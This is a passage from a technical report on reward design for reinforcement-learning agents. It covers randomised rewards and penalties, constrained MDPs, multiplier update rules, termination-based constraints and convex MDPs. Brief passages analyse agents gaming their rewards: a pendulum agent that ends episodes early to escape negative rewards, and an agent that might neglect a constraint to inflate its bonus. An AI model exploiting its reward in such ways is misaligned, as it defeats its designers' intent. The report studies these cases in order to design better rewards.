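where the noise terms G_a are independent draws that Bob sees before he acts. Each one has a *Gumbel distribution*, which a computer can generate as −log(−log u) from a random number u between 0 and 1. For a 70/30 split, A pays −0.36 plus its noise and B pays −1.20 plus its noise. Bob takes whichever payment is higher at that step.

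A short calculation shows why he takes each action with the right probability. Write p_a for π(a | s). The highest payment is also the one for which the following quantity is smallest:

```
exp(−(log p_a + G_a)) = exp(−G_a) / p_a = (−log u_a) / p_a
```

The quantity −log u_a has an exponential distribution with rate 1, like the waiting time for an event that happens once per minute on average. Dividing it by p_a gives an exponential distribution with rate p_a. If there are several such events, the chance that a given one happens first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. The rates here are probabilities that add up to 1, so action a comes first with probability p_a.

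Even in a problem with many states, Bob does best to take the highest payment each time. The expected value of the highest payment is about 0.577 in every state, whatever the probabilities in π. All future states are worth the same, so he gains nothing by accepting a lower payment now to reach a different one. The formula gives minus infinity for actions that π never takes, so Alice should use a large fixed penalty for those instead.

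The noise has the same mean for both actions, so if Alice hides it, Bob compares −0.36 with −1.20 and always takes A.

Economists call such models *random utility models*. Two commuters with the same fares and journey times may choose differently because one has heavy bags and the other is enjoying the sunshine. An observer who can't see these details can only assign a probability to each choice, even though each commuter has a definite best option. Bob is like the commuter because he can see Alice's noise.

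Small errors in the payments affect the two methods differently. Suppose Alice accidentally adds 0.001 to the payment for A at every step. With the matching reward, Bob's behaviour doesn't change, because he still loses almost 1 by not matching. With Gumbel noise, the probability of A rises from 0.7 to about 0.7002.

### Hidden draws that last

When a hidden draw stays fixed for a whole run, unlike noise that changes at every step, Bob can use each reward to help predict later ones. In the opening example, he takes A first because it is more likely to give a reward, and after one step he knows the draw. He misses one reward in 30% of runs, which reduces his expected total from 10 to 9.7 and increases A's discounted share from 70% to 73%. If the rewards were noisier, he would take longer to learn the draw.

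Learning the result of a random draw isn't always worthwhile. Suppose A always gives a reward of 1, while a hidden draw at the start decides whether B gives 5 for the whole run, with probability 0.1, or nothing. Trying B once loses Bob 0.5 on average at that step. If B turns out to give 5, he gains 4 at every later step, which is worth 0.4γ/(1 − γ) in expectation. He should therefore try B only if γ is above 5/9. If γ is lower, he always takes A and Alice's draw doesn't affect his behaviour. If γ is higher, he tries B in every run, although B gives no reward in nine runs out of ten. If B is dangerous, Alice may not want to encourage him to try it.

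Bob can learn about the draw only if he sees his rewards while he acts and remembers them. Many agents do neither, because their designers use the reward in training to adjust a policy that chooses actions from the current state alone. If Alice makes a new hidden draw for each training run, the same policy has to handle every draw, so the best it can do is maximise the average reward.

In the monitoring problem, drawing the pair (0.1, 0) with probability ⅔ and (0, 2) with probability ⅓ gives an average of about (0.07, 0.67). Both numbers are below 1 and the second is larger, so an agent that maximises the average reward alternates between R₀ and R₂ and never visits R₁. The draw met both requirements when Bob could see it, but when he can't, it works no better than a fixed reward.

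If Bob does see his rewards and has a memory, one visit to R₂ reveals the draw. He stays if he receives 2, and if he receives 0 he goes back to R₀ and alternates between R₀ and R₁ from then on. The visit takes at most two steps, which doesn't affect a long-run average, so in expectation he still spends a third of his time in each region.

Alice could also draw one reward at random and use it for all of Bob's training. He would then learn the best policy for that reward without being told which one she drew. If she trains many agents and draws separately for each, the mixture appears across agents instead of across runs.

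### Each action exactly once

No fixed reward can make 12 (action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second) and 21 (the reverse) the only optimal policies. Alice can instead toss a coin at the start of each run and show Bob the result. If it lands heads, she gives him a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with 12 and 0 for any other action. If it lands tails, she does the same for 21. Bob's only optimal policy in each run is then the one she drew, so he always does what she wants.

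Here one draw has to last for the whole run. If Alice tossed the coin again at every step, Bob might use action 1 on the left and then action 1 on the right. His choices in the two states need to be coordinated, and he can coordinate them only through the draw.

The occupancy measure doesn't record this coordination. If the transitions don't depend on Bob's actions, an equal mixture of 12 and 21 has the same occupancy as an equal mixture of 11 and 22, since both are at the point where the diagonals of the earlier rectangle cross. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step is at that point too. Alice accepts every run produced by the first mixture and no run produced by the second. She would lose what she wanted if she replaced her mixture with the single policy that has the same occupancy.

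Still, she doesn't need a draw if she only wants Bob to follow some acceptable policy. She can use a fixed reward for following 12. Similarly, for "always move in the same direction", she can pick one direction and reward that. The draw is useful if she wants each acceptable policy to be followed some of the time. Even then, Bob can't learn from the draw that she likes both equally. When she draws 12, following 21 earns him nothing, so he has no incentive to fall back on 21 if something prevents him from following 12.

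### When a fixed reward will do

An original test follows from the geometry of the polytope. Suppose Alice can decide from a behaviour's occupancy alone whether she accepts it. If at least one acceptable occupancy is a corner, a fixed reward can make the corresponding deterministic policy the only optimum. If none is a corner, no fixed reward can guarantee acceptable behaviour, because every reward has an optimal corner and Bob may choose the unacceptable policy there.

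Of the two requirements considered earlier, taking A at least 70% of the time passes this test because "always A" is a corner that meets it, while taking A between 65% and 75% of the time fails because no corner does. In a constrained problem, she usually has no suitable corner if she insists on the best feasible value. If she can accept a feasible deterministic policy that earns a little less, a fixed reward is enough, though that policy may be hard to find.

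When a problem fails the test, Alice should check whether Bob already sees something random, because a fixed reward can make use of it. *Dynamic Reward Design* (Liu, 2026) studies a firm that pays a worker to come to the office. The worker's cost of coming in varies from day to day, and only he knows it. In one example, the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best wage for a single day is 0.6. The worker comes in whenever his cost is below 0.6, which happens on 60% of days, even though the wage is fixed and he does not randomise. A wage of 0.7 would raise this to 70%.

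The state itself can serve as the random draw. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) shows that deterministic policies are sufficient, even with several criteria, in environments where no single state has a positive probability, as when the state includes an exact temperature. For example, Alice could get her 70/30 split with a fixed reward function that rewards A when the fifth decimal digit of the temperature is 0 to 6 and B when it is 7 to 9. This works only if Bob can read that digit and it is close to uniformly distributed.

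Liu also finds a use for randomness other than producing random behaviour. Over several days, and under certain assumptions about the costs, the best deterministic scheme lets the worker choose when to start and then pays him only if he works every day until the end. In a three-day example, the firm makes 1.01 on average, compared with 0.75 if it offers the best single-day wage each day. When a scheme of this kind is the best deterministic one, a stochastic scheme can do better because the firm can shift promised payments between outcomes. The firm randomises to keep its wage bill down. That motive rarely applies in reinforcement learning, where a reward is usually just a number that costs the designer nothing.

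If Alice does need to supply the draw, how often she should make it depends on its purpose. One draw per run is enough to collect varied data if there are many runs and only the overall spread matters. Staying unpredictable to an observer can require more. A guard who draws a route each evening and keeps to it is unpredictable at the start of the night, but a thief who watches for the first ten minutes may be able to work out the rest. The guard needs a new draw at each turning, and he has to see it without the thief seeing it.

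## What randomised rewards and penalties cost

Alice can draw rewards at random to get behaviour that no fixed reward makes strictly best. But she loses some control over individual runs, and she and Bob both need more information. How much these drawbacks matter depends on the problem and on how good the deterministic alternatives are. The figures for Alice and Bob below are original calculations.

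### Guarantees that hold only on average

In the monitoring problem, Alice's draw between two pairs of bonuses gives each region a third of Bob's time only on average. In two thirds of runs he never visits R₂, and in the rest he goes to R₂ and stays there. This might be good enough for a fleet of several hundred robots, since about a third of the fleet's time goes to each region, but not for a single robot that has to watch all three.

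Alice can divide each run into epochs and draw a new pair for each one. After n epochs, the share that went to R₂ has a standard deviation of √(⅔ × ⅓ / n), or about 0.47/√n. Two standard deviations fall below 0.05 after 356 epochs. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use ten-step epochs in one of their experiments on this problem, and at that length 356 epochs would take 3,560 steps. If Alice instead tosses a fair coin before every move and rewards Bob for matching it, about 830 steps are enough.

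A fixed rotation brings R₂'s share of the epochs close to one third much faster than random draws do. Suppose Alice repeats a cycle of three epochs, using the pair that favours R₁, then the pair that favours R₂, then the first pair again. R₂'s share is within 0.05 of one third from the sixth epoch onwards, because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Adjusting the multipliers whenever Bob falls behind also corrects errors faster than redrawing the multipliers does. Random draws have the advantage over a rotation that an intruder can't learn the pattern.

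A policy can meet a safety limit on average and still break it in some runs. In the two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, drawing the multiplier at random meets the threshold of 0 on average, but in a fifth of runs the agent moves and gets a second reward of −1. In this example, always staying meets the threshold in every run but halves the main value, from 0.4 to 0.2.

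If Alice needs such a guarantee for a total cost, she can get it without a random draw by tracking the cost so far in the state, as Jiang and colleagues do. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a similar method by Sootla and colleagues, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the total cost exceeds the limit.

### Rare, large penalties

A common reason to make a penalty random is to save on inspections. If it is expensive to check whether Bob has broken a rule, Alice can check one time in a hundred and make the penalty a hundred times as large. Economists make a similar argument for combining heavy fines with few inspections. The expected penalty stays the same, but Bob has to learn it from much noisier experience:

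| Chance of penalty | Size | Variance | Tries needed to estimate the mean to within 0.1 | Chance of no penalty in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 380 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 3,500 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 38,000 | 37% |

The number of tries is for 95% confidence and comes from the usual formula, 1.96² × variance / 0.1².

Suppose Bob gains 0.5 each time he breaks the rule, before any penalty. The expected penalty is 1, so he does better on average to obey. But if he breaks the rule 100 times and judges by his average result, there is a 37% chance that he never receives the penalty and so concludes that breaking the rule is worthwhile. Outside a simulation, each violation could also do real harm.

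Alice may save less on inspections than she expects. If she inspects 1% of 38,000 tries, she makes 380 inspections, whereas Bob would have learned the size of a guaranteed penalty from just one. Infrequent inspections save her money only if she has to keep checking long after he has learned. If inspections cost nothing, she should charge the mean penalty every time.

All this assumes that Bob maximises expected return. Suppose an agent will instead receive 100 for a run, values a total of x at √x, and decides once whether to break the rule. A 1% chance of losing everything gives it an average value of 9.9, the same as a certain total of 98.01. The random penalty therefore deters this agent as much as a certain penalty of 1.99. To match a certain penalty of 1, Alice could reduce the random penalty from 100 to about 75. An agent that likes risk and values x at x² treats the random penalty of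 100 like a certain one of only 0.5. Alice therefore needs to know the agent's attitude to risk to set a random penalty, but not to set a certain one.

### Ending a run at random

Another way to penalise an agent is to end its run early, so that it loses all later rewards. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends the run whenever the agent violates a constraint, on the grounds that an ideal policy would never violate one, so the agent needn't learn what to do afterwards.

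Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) use *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations") to train a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms, including limits on joint torque and contact force. A violation ends the agent's future rewards with a probability δ that grows with the size of the violation. For constraints that the robot must never break, δ can reach 1. For the others, the maximum δ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore and learn to recover from violations.

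The algorithm multiplies the current and future rewards by 1 − δ instead of making the draw, which gives the same expected value. If Bob has rewards of 10 at stake and δ is 0.1, he would lose all 10 with probability 0.1 in a real draw, with a variance of 9, whereas he always loses exactly 1 when the rewards are multiplied by 0.9.

The results on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs, were:

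| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End the rewards at every violation | 0 | – |
| Penalty-based method (N-P3O) | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

When every violation ended the rewards, the robot learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives useful feedback. On a real obstacle course, robots trained with CaT succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. These results are good evidence for a penalty that increases with the size of the violation, but not for randomness, since CaT replaces the random draw with its mean.

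Such a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. Suppose Bob can get a reward of 1 per step without violating anything, for a discounted total of 10 with γ = 0.9. If he violates a constraint at every step with δ = 0.1, the same rewards are worth only 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. A shortcut that violates the constraint at every step is therefore still optimal if its rewards are more than 2.1 times as large. With γ = 0.99, the value that Chane-Sane and colleagues use, they would have to be more than 12 times as large. The strength of the penalty depends on a discount factor that the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

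*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of termination solves a constrained problem in which the agent maximises the reward it earns while it "survives", subject to a minimum probability of surviving until a randomly chosen step. For a fixed multiplier, the constraint amounts to a constant bonus for every step survived.

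Milosevic and colleagues also prove that a given survival probability does not in general limit the expected total cost. Suppose the probability of surviving a total cost of c is e^(−c). A policy that always incurs a cost of 0.1 survives with probability 0.905. A policy that incurs a cost of 100 in 9.5% of runs and nothing in the rest also survives with probability 0.905, but its expected cost is 9.5. Survival probability and expected cost correspond when the accumulated cost at the random step has an exponential distribution. They therefore recommend survival constraints for limits that apply at each moment, such as joint torque, and ordinary cost constraints for budgets such as fuel.

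Ending an episode penalises the agent only if it would otherwise have earned positive rewards. In a pendulum task with only negative rewards, *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) finds a local optimum where the agent steers the pendulum out of bounds to end the episode and avoid further negative rewards. A penalty for terminating, or a bonus for each step in bounds, can reduce the problem.

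*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with CaT. Multiplying the reward by 1 − δ also shrinks any other penalties it contains. If a robot receives a penalty of 2 for using too much power, a violation with δ = 0.25 reduces that penalty to 1.5, and a violation with δ = 1 removes it. The paper avoids this by turning each such penalty into a bounded, non-negative reward, such as a reward for saving power. In simulations of a legged robot on the Moon, the trained policy broke none of the hard constraints.

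### What Bob needs to see

If Alice wants Bob to respond to a draw from the start, she has to show it to him, which makes it part of his state. With ten states and 31 possible rewards, he has to learn what to do in 310 combinations instead of ten. Learning may be easier in practice when the draws are multipliers, because the best behaviour is often the same for similar multipliers and a neural network can generalise between them.

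Bob may also learn to follow the signal without learning anything about the policy behind it. If Alice rewards him for matching actions sampled from her 70/30 policy, his best policy is to copy the action the signal shows, and copying would work just as well if the target were 30/70. If a fault makes the signal always show A, he always takes A, and anyone who can tamper with the signal can control his actions.

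With a fixed reward, Bob needs no signal from Alice after training. A matching reward requires her to keep sampling from the target policy for as long as he acts. She could get the same result by telling him each action to take, whereas drawing multipliers at least leaves him something to learn.

### What Alice needs to know

Alice can choose the right probabilities only if she knows what Bob will do after each draw and how that will divide his time. In the monitoring problem, she assumed Bob would spend half his time in R₁ when he alternates between R₀ and R₁. Suppose she doesn't know that one in five of his attempts to leave R₀ fails. He then spends only 44.4% of his time in R₁ under that draw, so R₁'s overall share falls to 29.6%, below the required third, and repeating the random draw over more runs doesn't correct this.

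Deterministic schemes can need as much information as randomised ones. For example, a fixed rotation of bonuses would fail in the same way as the draw if Bob sometimes got stuck in R₀.

The task can be harder still if the agent already has preferences of its own. In *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) consider a designer who adds payments to an agent's existing reward, knowing only that this reward is one of a finite list. She wants the agent to reach certain target states with the highest possible probability, at the lowest worst-case cost. They prove that finding the best sequence of payments is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is a stronger condition than NP-hard. If the designer knows the agent's reward, she can find the best payments in polynomial time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes the whole reward,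 so this difficulty arises mainly when the agent is a person, a firm or a system that someone else has already trained.

### Whether anyone believes the draw

A random scheme may also fail because the agent doesn't trust it. The best evidence on this comes from Liu's economic model of a firm that pays a worker to come to the office. Liu proves that, under his assumptions, some random scheme earns the firm strictly more than the best deterministic scheme whenever the deterministic one lets the worker choose his first day and then requires him to work until the end.

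In the improved scheme, if the worker's cost on the first day is moderately high, the firm sends him home with a small probability instead of always having him work. If it sends him home, it promises him a larger payment at the end, provided he works every remaining day. Without that promise, a worker who stayed at home on the first day would have no reason to keep coming in.

Liu doesn't say how large the gain is. A calculation made for this report suggests that it can be small in his three-day example. If the rest of the scheme stays the same, the firm can send the worker home with a probability of at most about 8%, which adds about 0.006 to its expected profit of 1.01. A fully optimised random scheme might do better.

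The firm also has a strong incentive to cheat. Suppose the worker's cost on the first day is 1.6. If he is sent home after the draw, the firm owes him about 5.6 for two days' work. If he is told to work, it owes him 4.6 for three days. By telling him to work when he should have been sent home, the firm would save about 1 and gain a day's work worth 2, and the worker couldn't tell from a single draw that it had lied. Liu warns that a random scheme may be impossible to implement if the agent doesn't trust the firm to randomise.

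Bob has less reason to worry if Alice shows him each draw before he acts and always follows it. His best action then depends only on the draw he sees, even if she has changed the probabilities. If inspections are hidden, he has to rely on her word or on long experience. Suppose Alice says she inspects 1% of the time but never does. Bob would have to break the rule 299 times without a penalty before the chance of such a record, at the rate she claims, fell below 5%.

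Even if Bob trusts the draw, the people his actions affect may not. Szepesvári's remark that randomisation can be hard to sell applies to driverless cars as well as to websites. A record of the draws would let Alice show which bonuses were in force and that Bob responded to them correctly. But if something goes wrong in R₂ during a run in which he never went there, she has to explain why she left the choice to chance. Her explanation would be especially weak if Bob has memory, because he could then follow a fixed six-step cycle that gives every region its third of the time in every run. A coin toss is much easier to defend when two patients have an equal claim to a single dose of medicine.

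## Rewards that are adjusted while the agent learns or acts

Alice can adjust the reward in response to what Bob has done, rather than drawing it at random. If he has neglected something, she raises the bonus for it. She then doesn't have to work out in advance how often to use each reward.

### Raising the multiplier when Bob falls short

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this idea to solve constrained problems. They divide a run into epochs of T₀ steps and keep the multipliers fixed during each epoch. At the end of an epoch, every multiplier changes according to the rule

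λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η(θ_i − R_i))

Here θ_i is the threshold, R_i is the average constraint reward per step during the epoch, and η is a step size that Alice chooses. The multiplier rises if Bob fell short of the threshold and falls if he exceeded it.

The two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the rule at work. As before, the threshold is 0, and the agent moves if λ is below 1 and stays if λ is above 1. Suppose each epoch contains enough runs for the averages to be accurate. With η = 0.4, an original calculation gives:

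| Epochs | λ | Choice on the left | Average second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0, 0.24, 0.48, 0.72, 0.96 | Move | −0.6 |
| 6–8 | 1.2, 1.12, 1.04 | Stay | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.96 | Move | −0.6 |
| 10–12 | 1.2, 1.12, 1.04 | Stay | 0.2 |

From the fifth epoch onwards, the agent repeats a cycle of moving for one epoch and staying for three. Over each cycle, its second reward averages 0 and its main reward averages 0.4, the best feasible value. Alice would have needed to know the proportions ¼ and ¾ to draw the multipliers at random, but here the rule produces them without her having to know them.

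Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multipliers as a form of memory. If a multiplier starts at zero and the rule never has to keep it from going negative, it equals η times Bob's accumulated shortfall. Stopping it at zero limits how much Bob can offset later shortfalls by exceeding a threshold earlier.

### One policy for all multipliers

Bob has to know what to do whenever the multipliers change. The method therefore has two phases:

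1. In training, Bob learns the single policy described earlier, which takes the multipliers as an extra input. His reward is r₀ + Σ_i λ_i(r_i − θ_i), and the update rule plays no part yet.
2. In execution, the multipliers start at zero. Bob follows the trained policy for an epoch, the rule updates the multipliers, and he continues with the new ones for as long as he acts.

The more common *primal-dual* methods update the multipliers and the policy together, so Bob has to relearn his behaviour whenever the best response changes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried both approaches on the monitoring problem. In the primal-dual run, the multiplier for R₁ passed 1 at about epoch 382,000, but Bob didn't switch to staying in R₁ until about epoch 390,000, and his shortfall kept growing in the meantime. With the pre-trained policy, he switched as soon as the multiplier passed 1.

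### What the method guarantees

The main theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is about long-run averages. It assumes that some policy exceeds every threshold by a positive margin, that the constraint rewards are bounded, and that each epoch's average is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run value. The last assumption can fail when epochs are short, because Bob starts each one where the previous one ended. A second theorem instead assumes that epochs are long enough and that a technical condition holds, but its bound on the main reward is slightly weaker.

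Under these assumptions, Bob's behaviour meets every threshold in the long run with probability 1. His expected main reward is at most ηB²/2 below the constrained optimum. The theorem defines B as a bound on |r_i − θ_i| for each constraint separately, but the proof uses it as a bound on the length of the vector of all these differences, which can be larger.

In the monitoring problem, for example, the differences are ⅔ and −⅓ when Bob is in R₁. The squared length of this vector is 5/9, and no other region gives a larger one. With the experiment's step size of η = 0.5, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.139, compared with an optimum of 0.333. Using only the largest single difference, ⅔, would understate the bound as 0.111. A step size of 0.05 reduces the correct bound to 0.014.

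The theorem doesn't guarantee that any individual policy Bob follows is optimal, or even feasible. In the monitoring experiment, the policy for R₁ switched between always leaving and always staying. Neither meets the requirements, although Bob's time in R₁ averaged one third over all the epochs. Alice therefore can't stop the updates and keep the current policy, but has to continue them for as long as Bob acts.

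In the larger version of the problem, the agent must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in the four regions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the trained policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers after every step with η = 0.01. Every run met all four requirements, and the average time in each region was well above its minimum. This is good evidence that the method can meet thresholds in individual runs. The experiment could not measure the loss in main reward, because the main reward was zero everywhere. The requirements also left half of the agent's time free.

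*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single multiplier limits the total cost of a trajectory but doesn't guarantee safety in each state. Constraining every state separately would require a multiplier for each one, and a continuous environment has infinitely many states.

### Why the shortfall shrinks quickly

The update rule also shows how fast Bob approaches the thresholds. Stopping a multiplier at zero can only raise it, so after each epoch

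new λ_i ≥ old λ_i + η(θ_i − R_i)

Adding up these inequalities over K epochs, starting from λ_i = 0, and dividing by ηK gives

average shortfall ≤ (final λ_i) / (ηK)

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average shortfall after K epochs therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/K. If Alice instead draws the multipliers independently for each epoch, random errors shrink only as 1/√K. In the two-state example, λ never exceeds 1.2, so the average shortfall is at most 3/K, which falls to 0.05 after 60 epochs. With independent draws in the proportions ¼ and ¾, the average second reward has a standard deviation of about 0.35/√K, and two standard deviations fall to 0.05 only after about 192 epochs.

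The difference arises because the rule responds to the rewards Bob receives. If he has bad luck in one epoch, the multiplier rises and he makes up for it later. An independent draw does not depend on earlier epochs.

The result depends on the multipliers staying bounded. The proof of the main theorem shows that they tend to fall once they become large, and do so sooner if some feasible policy exceeds the thresholds by a wide margin. When noise occasionally pushes a multiplier very high, the bound on the shortfall is weaker.

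A smaller step size η reduces the possible loss in main reward, but Bob takes longer to respond to a shortfall. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which studies several agents with shared constraints, sets the step size to β/√K for a run of K episodes, where β is a constant. Substituting this into the inequality above gives a bound on the average shortfall that shrinks as 1/√K instead of 1/K.

### When Alice scores the whole occupancy measure

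Some goals concern how Bob divides his time but have no thresholds. Alice may want him to spread his visits as evenly as possible, or to imitate an expert whose occupancy measure she has recorded. She can express such a goal by asking Bob to minimise a function f(ν) of his occupancy measure ν. For even visits, f can be minus the *entropy* of ν, which measures how spread out ν is. For imitation, f can be the squared distance between ν and the expert's occupancy measure.

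The problem is called a *convex MDP* if f is convex, meaning that its value at a weighted average of two points never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at those points. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that for some of these problems no fixed Markov reward has the same set of solutions. This is because every such reward has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the most spread-out occupancy may require a stochastic one.

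Their solution is a game between a policy player, who chooses ν, and a reward player, who assigns a cost c(s, a) to each state-action pair. A cost is a negative reward. The game uses the *Fenchel conjugate* of f, defined as f*(c) = max_x (c·x − f(x)), where c·x is the inner product. For a suitably well-behaved convex f,

f(ν) = max_c [c·ν − f*(c)]

For fixed costs, f*(c) is a constant and c·ν is linear in the occupancy, so the policy player has an ordinary MDP with reward −c and can solve it with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each round, the reward player chooses new costs based on the earlier policies, and the policy player responds.

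A simple strategy for the reward player is to set the costs to the gradient of f at the average of all earlier occupancies. The resulting rewards are easy to interpret:

- For entropy, the reward is −log ν̄(s, a), apart from a constant, where ν̄ is the average occupancy so far. Bob earns more for state-action pairs he has rarely visited.
- For squared distance from a target, the reward is twice the target's share minus Bob's average share. He earns a bonus where he is behind the target and pays a penalty where he is ahead.

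Alice's 70/30 split is a small example. A has the higher reward whenever Bob has taken it less than 70% of the time so far, so his best policy is then "always A", and it switches to "always B" once he has taken A more than 70% of the time. Starting with A, he plays A, B, A, A, B, A, A, B, A, A, which contains seven As in ten rounds. After K rounds, the share of A differs from 0.7 by at most 0.7/K (original calculation).

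Like a fixed rotation, this produces the right shares, but someone who knows the rule and has counted Bob's past choices can still predict his next one.

### Why the average works and the last policy may not

In the 70/30 example, every policy Bob follows takes a single action all the time, so stopping after any round leaves him with the wrong behaviour. The average is correct for a more general reason. Let L(ν, c) = c·ν − f*(c), and suppose that over K rounds both players do nearly as well as the best single choice they could have made in hindsight. If their average losses compared with that choice, called their *regrets*, are at most ε for the policy player and δ for the reward player, then

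```
f(ν̄) = max_c  average of L(ν_k, c)
     ≤ average of L(ν_k, c_k) + δ
     ≤ min_ν  average of L(ν, c_k) + ε + δ
     ≤ f(ν_opt) + ε + δ
```

The first line holds because L is linear in occupancy, so its value at the average occupancy is the average of its values. The second line uses the definition of the reward player's regret, and the third uses the definition of the policy player's. The last line holds because L(ν_opt, c_k) is at most f(ν_opt). Zahavy and colleagues give algorithms for which both regrets shrink as 1/√K, so the average occupancy approaches the optimum at that rate. The argument does not show that the final occupancy ν_K is close to the optimum.

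Zahavy and colleagues show that the policy player doesn't have to solve every MDP completely, because some learning algorithms can change their policy a little after each new reward and still have low regret. The guarantee requires f to be convex. They note that it doesn't cover DIAYN, a popular method for learning diverse skills, because DIAYN maximises a convex function instead of minimising it.

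Alice can draw one of the K policies for each run or compute a single policy from their average occupancy. Averaging their action probabilities in each state is generally wrong, as in the workshop robot example. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues suggest acting on the average of the policies, and readers could easily take their formula to mean averaging the action probabilities.

### Getting a single policy at the end

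It would be more convenient if the last policy were itself correct. To achieve this, Szepesvári proposes updating the policy much more slowly than the multiplier. He tests the idea on a problem with one state and two actions. The first action gives a reward of −1 and the second gives 0, but the agent must choose the first with a probability x that is at least ½. The solution is x = ½, and the best multiplier is λ = 1. At each update, x rises if λ is above 1 and falls if λ is below 1, while λ rises if x is below ½ and falls if x is above ½.

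In one of Szepesvári's simulations, the step sizes at update k are 1/k for the policy and 1/√k for the multiplier, so the multiplier changes faster. The policy converges to ½, though slowly and with swings that he finds worrying. When he swaps the step sizes, the multiplier converges to 1 but the policy keeps swinging between 0 and 1, because it becomes deterministic before the multiplier has changed much. A faster multiplier reverses the policy's movement soon after it passes ½. He notes that nearly all earlier papers that used two speeds had made the multiplier the slower one.

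A calculation made for this report explains both results. If the step sizes a for the policy and b for the multiplier change slowly, b(x − ½)² + a(λ − 1)² stays roughly constant over a swing, so the swings in x are about √(a/b) times as large as those in λ. With a = 1/k and b = 1/√k, this ratio is k^(−1/4). If λ can't go below zero, its swings around 1 settle at a size of about 1, so after 10,000 updates x still moves between roughly 0.4 and 0.6. Halving that range takes 16 times as many updates. If the step sizes are swapped, the ratio grows with k, and only the limits at 0 and 1 bound x.

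The method also needs a learner that changes its action probabilities gradually. An agent that always switches to the action with the highest estimated value would jump between the extremes no matter how quickly or slowly the multiplier changes. Szepesvári wrote in 2020 that he hadn't seen a complete analysis of the approach.

Later work changes the updates and proves that the last policy converges, which is a much stronger guarantee than convergence of an average. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses an *optimistic* method, which updates the policy and the multiplier, each with a forecast of the other's next change, to damp the swings. Under the paper's assumptions, the distance from the set of optimal policies and multipliers shrinks by at least a constant factor per update.

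Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, still say that the usual primal-dual guarantees hold for "an impractical mixture policy". Earlier methods that output a single policy required Bob to solve a whole MDP, with an added bonus for randomness, each time the multipliers changed. Lu and colleagues keep the bonus, add a similar stabilising term for the multipliers, and update the policy and multipliers together. They prove stronger guarantees for the last policy than those of earlier methods of this kind, including for large problems in which Bob approximates values with linear functions.

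### Putting the shortfall in the state

Alice can also avoid changing the reward function by giving Bob a running tally of his shortfall and making the reward depend on it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, from September 2026, does this for long-run averages with one constraint. If the tally goes from z to z′ during a step, Bob receives

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

The function Φ is zero when z is negative, rises as Λz²/(2W) between 0 and W, and then rises linearly with slope Λ. The penalty for each extra unit of shortfall therefore starts small and grows with the shortfall, but never exceeds Λ. When Bob adds up his rewards over a run that starts with a tally of zero, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so his total is the original reward minus Φ at the final tally.

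The paper proves that, with high probability, Bob's total shortfall and his total loss of reward compared with the best feasible policy both grow roughly as √T over T steps, so their averages shrink roughly as 1/√T. This is slower than the 1/K rate above, but here Bob has to learn the transition probabilities as he acts. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can achieve a better rate for both totals. The proof covers environments where some policies produce several groups of recurring states, as in the monitoring problem.

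Tracking the tally takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm allows for about 23 million possible values in a run of 32,000 steps, the length of the paper's experiments. The total computation is still polynomial in the length of the run and the size of the environment. In simulations of one small environment, averaged over ten runs, both totals grew more slowly than the number of steps. Under two of the three earlier algorithms tested, the shortfall grew in proportion to the number of steps.

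### Does a moving reward still count as a reward?

An adjusted reward isn't a Markov reward on the original states, because the same action in the same state can give different rewards depending on what Bob did earlier. The methods in this section therefore don't contradict the limits on fixed rewards. But if the state includes the tally or the multipliers, the reward function is fixed again, and Bob can maximise it like any other.

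This works directly for the reward based on Φ, since Bob plans with the tally in mind. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method, by contrast, he trains as though the current multipliers will last forever. A Bob who foresaw the updates might try to exploit them, for example by neglecting a region to raise its bonus and then collecting the bonus. An original calculation shows that he can gain only a little this way. Suppose that there is one constraint, that epoch averages are accurate, and that Bob maximises his undiscounted total. Write g_k = R_k − θ for his surplus in epoch k. Squaring the update rule and adding up over K epochs from λ = 0 gives

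Σ_k λ_k g_k ≤ (η/2) Σ_k g_k² − (final λ)² / (2η)

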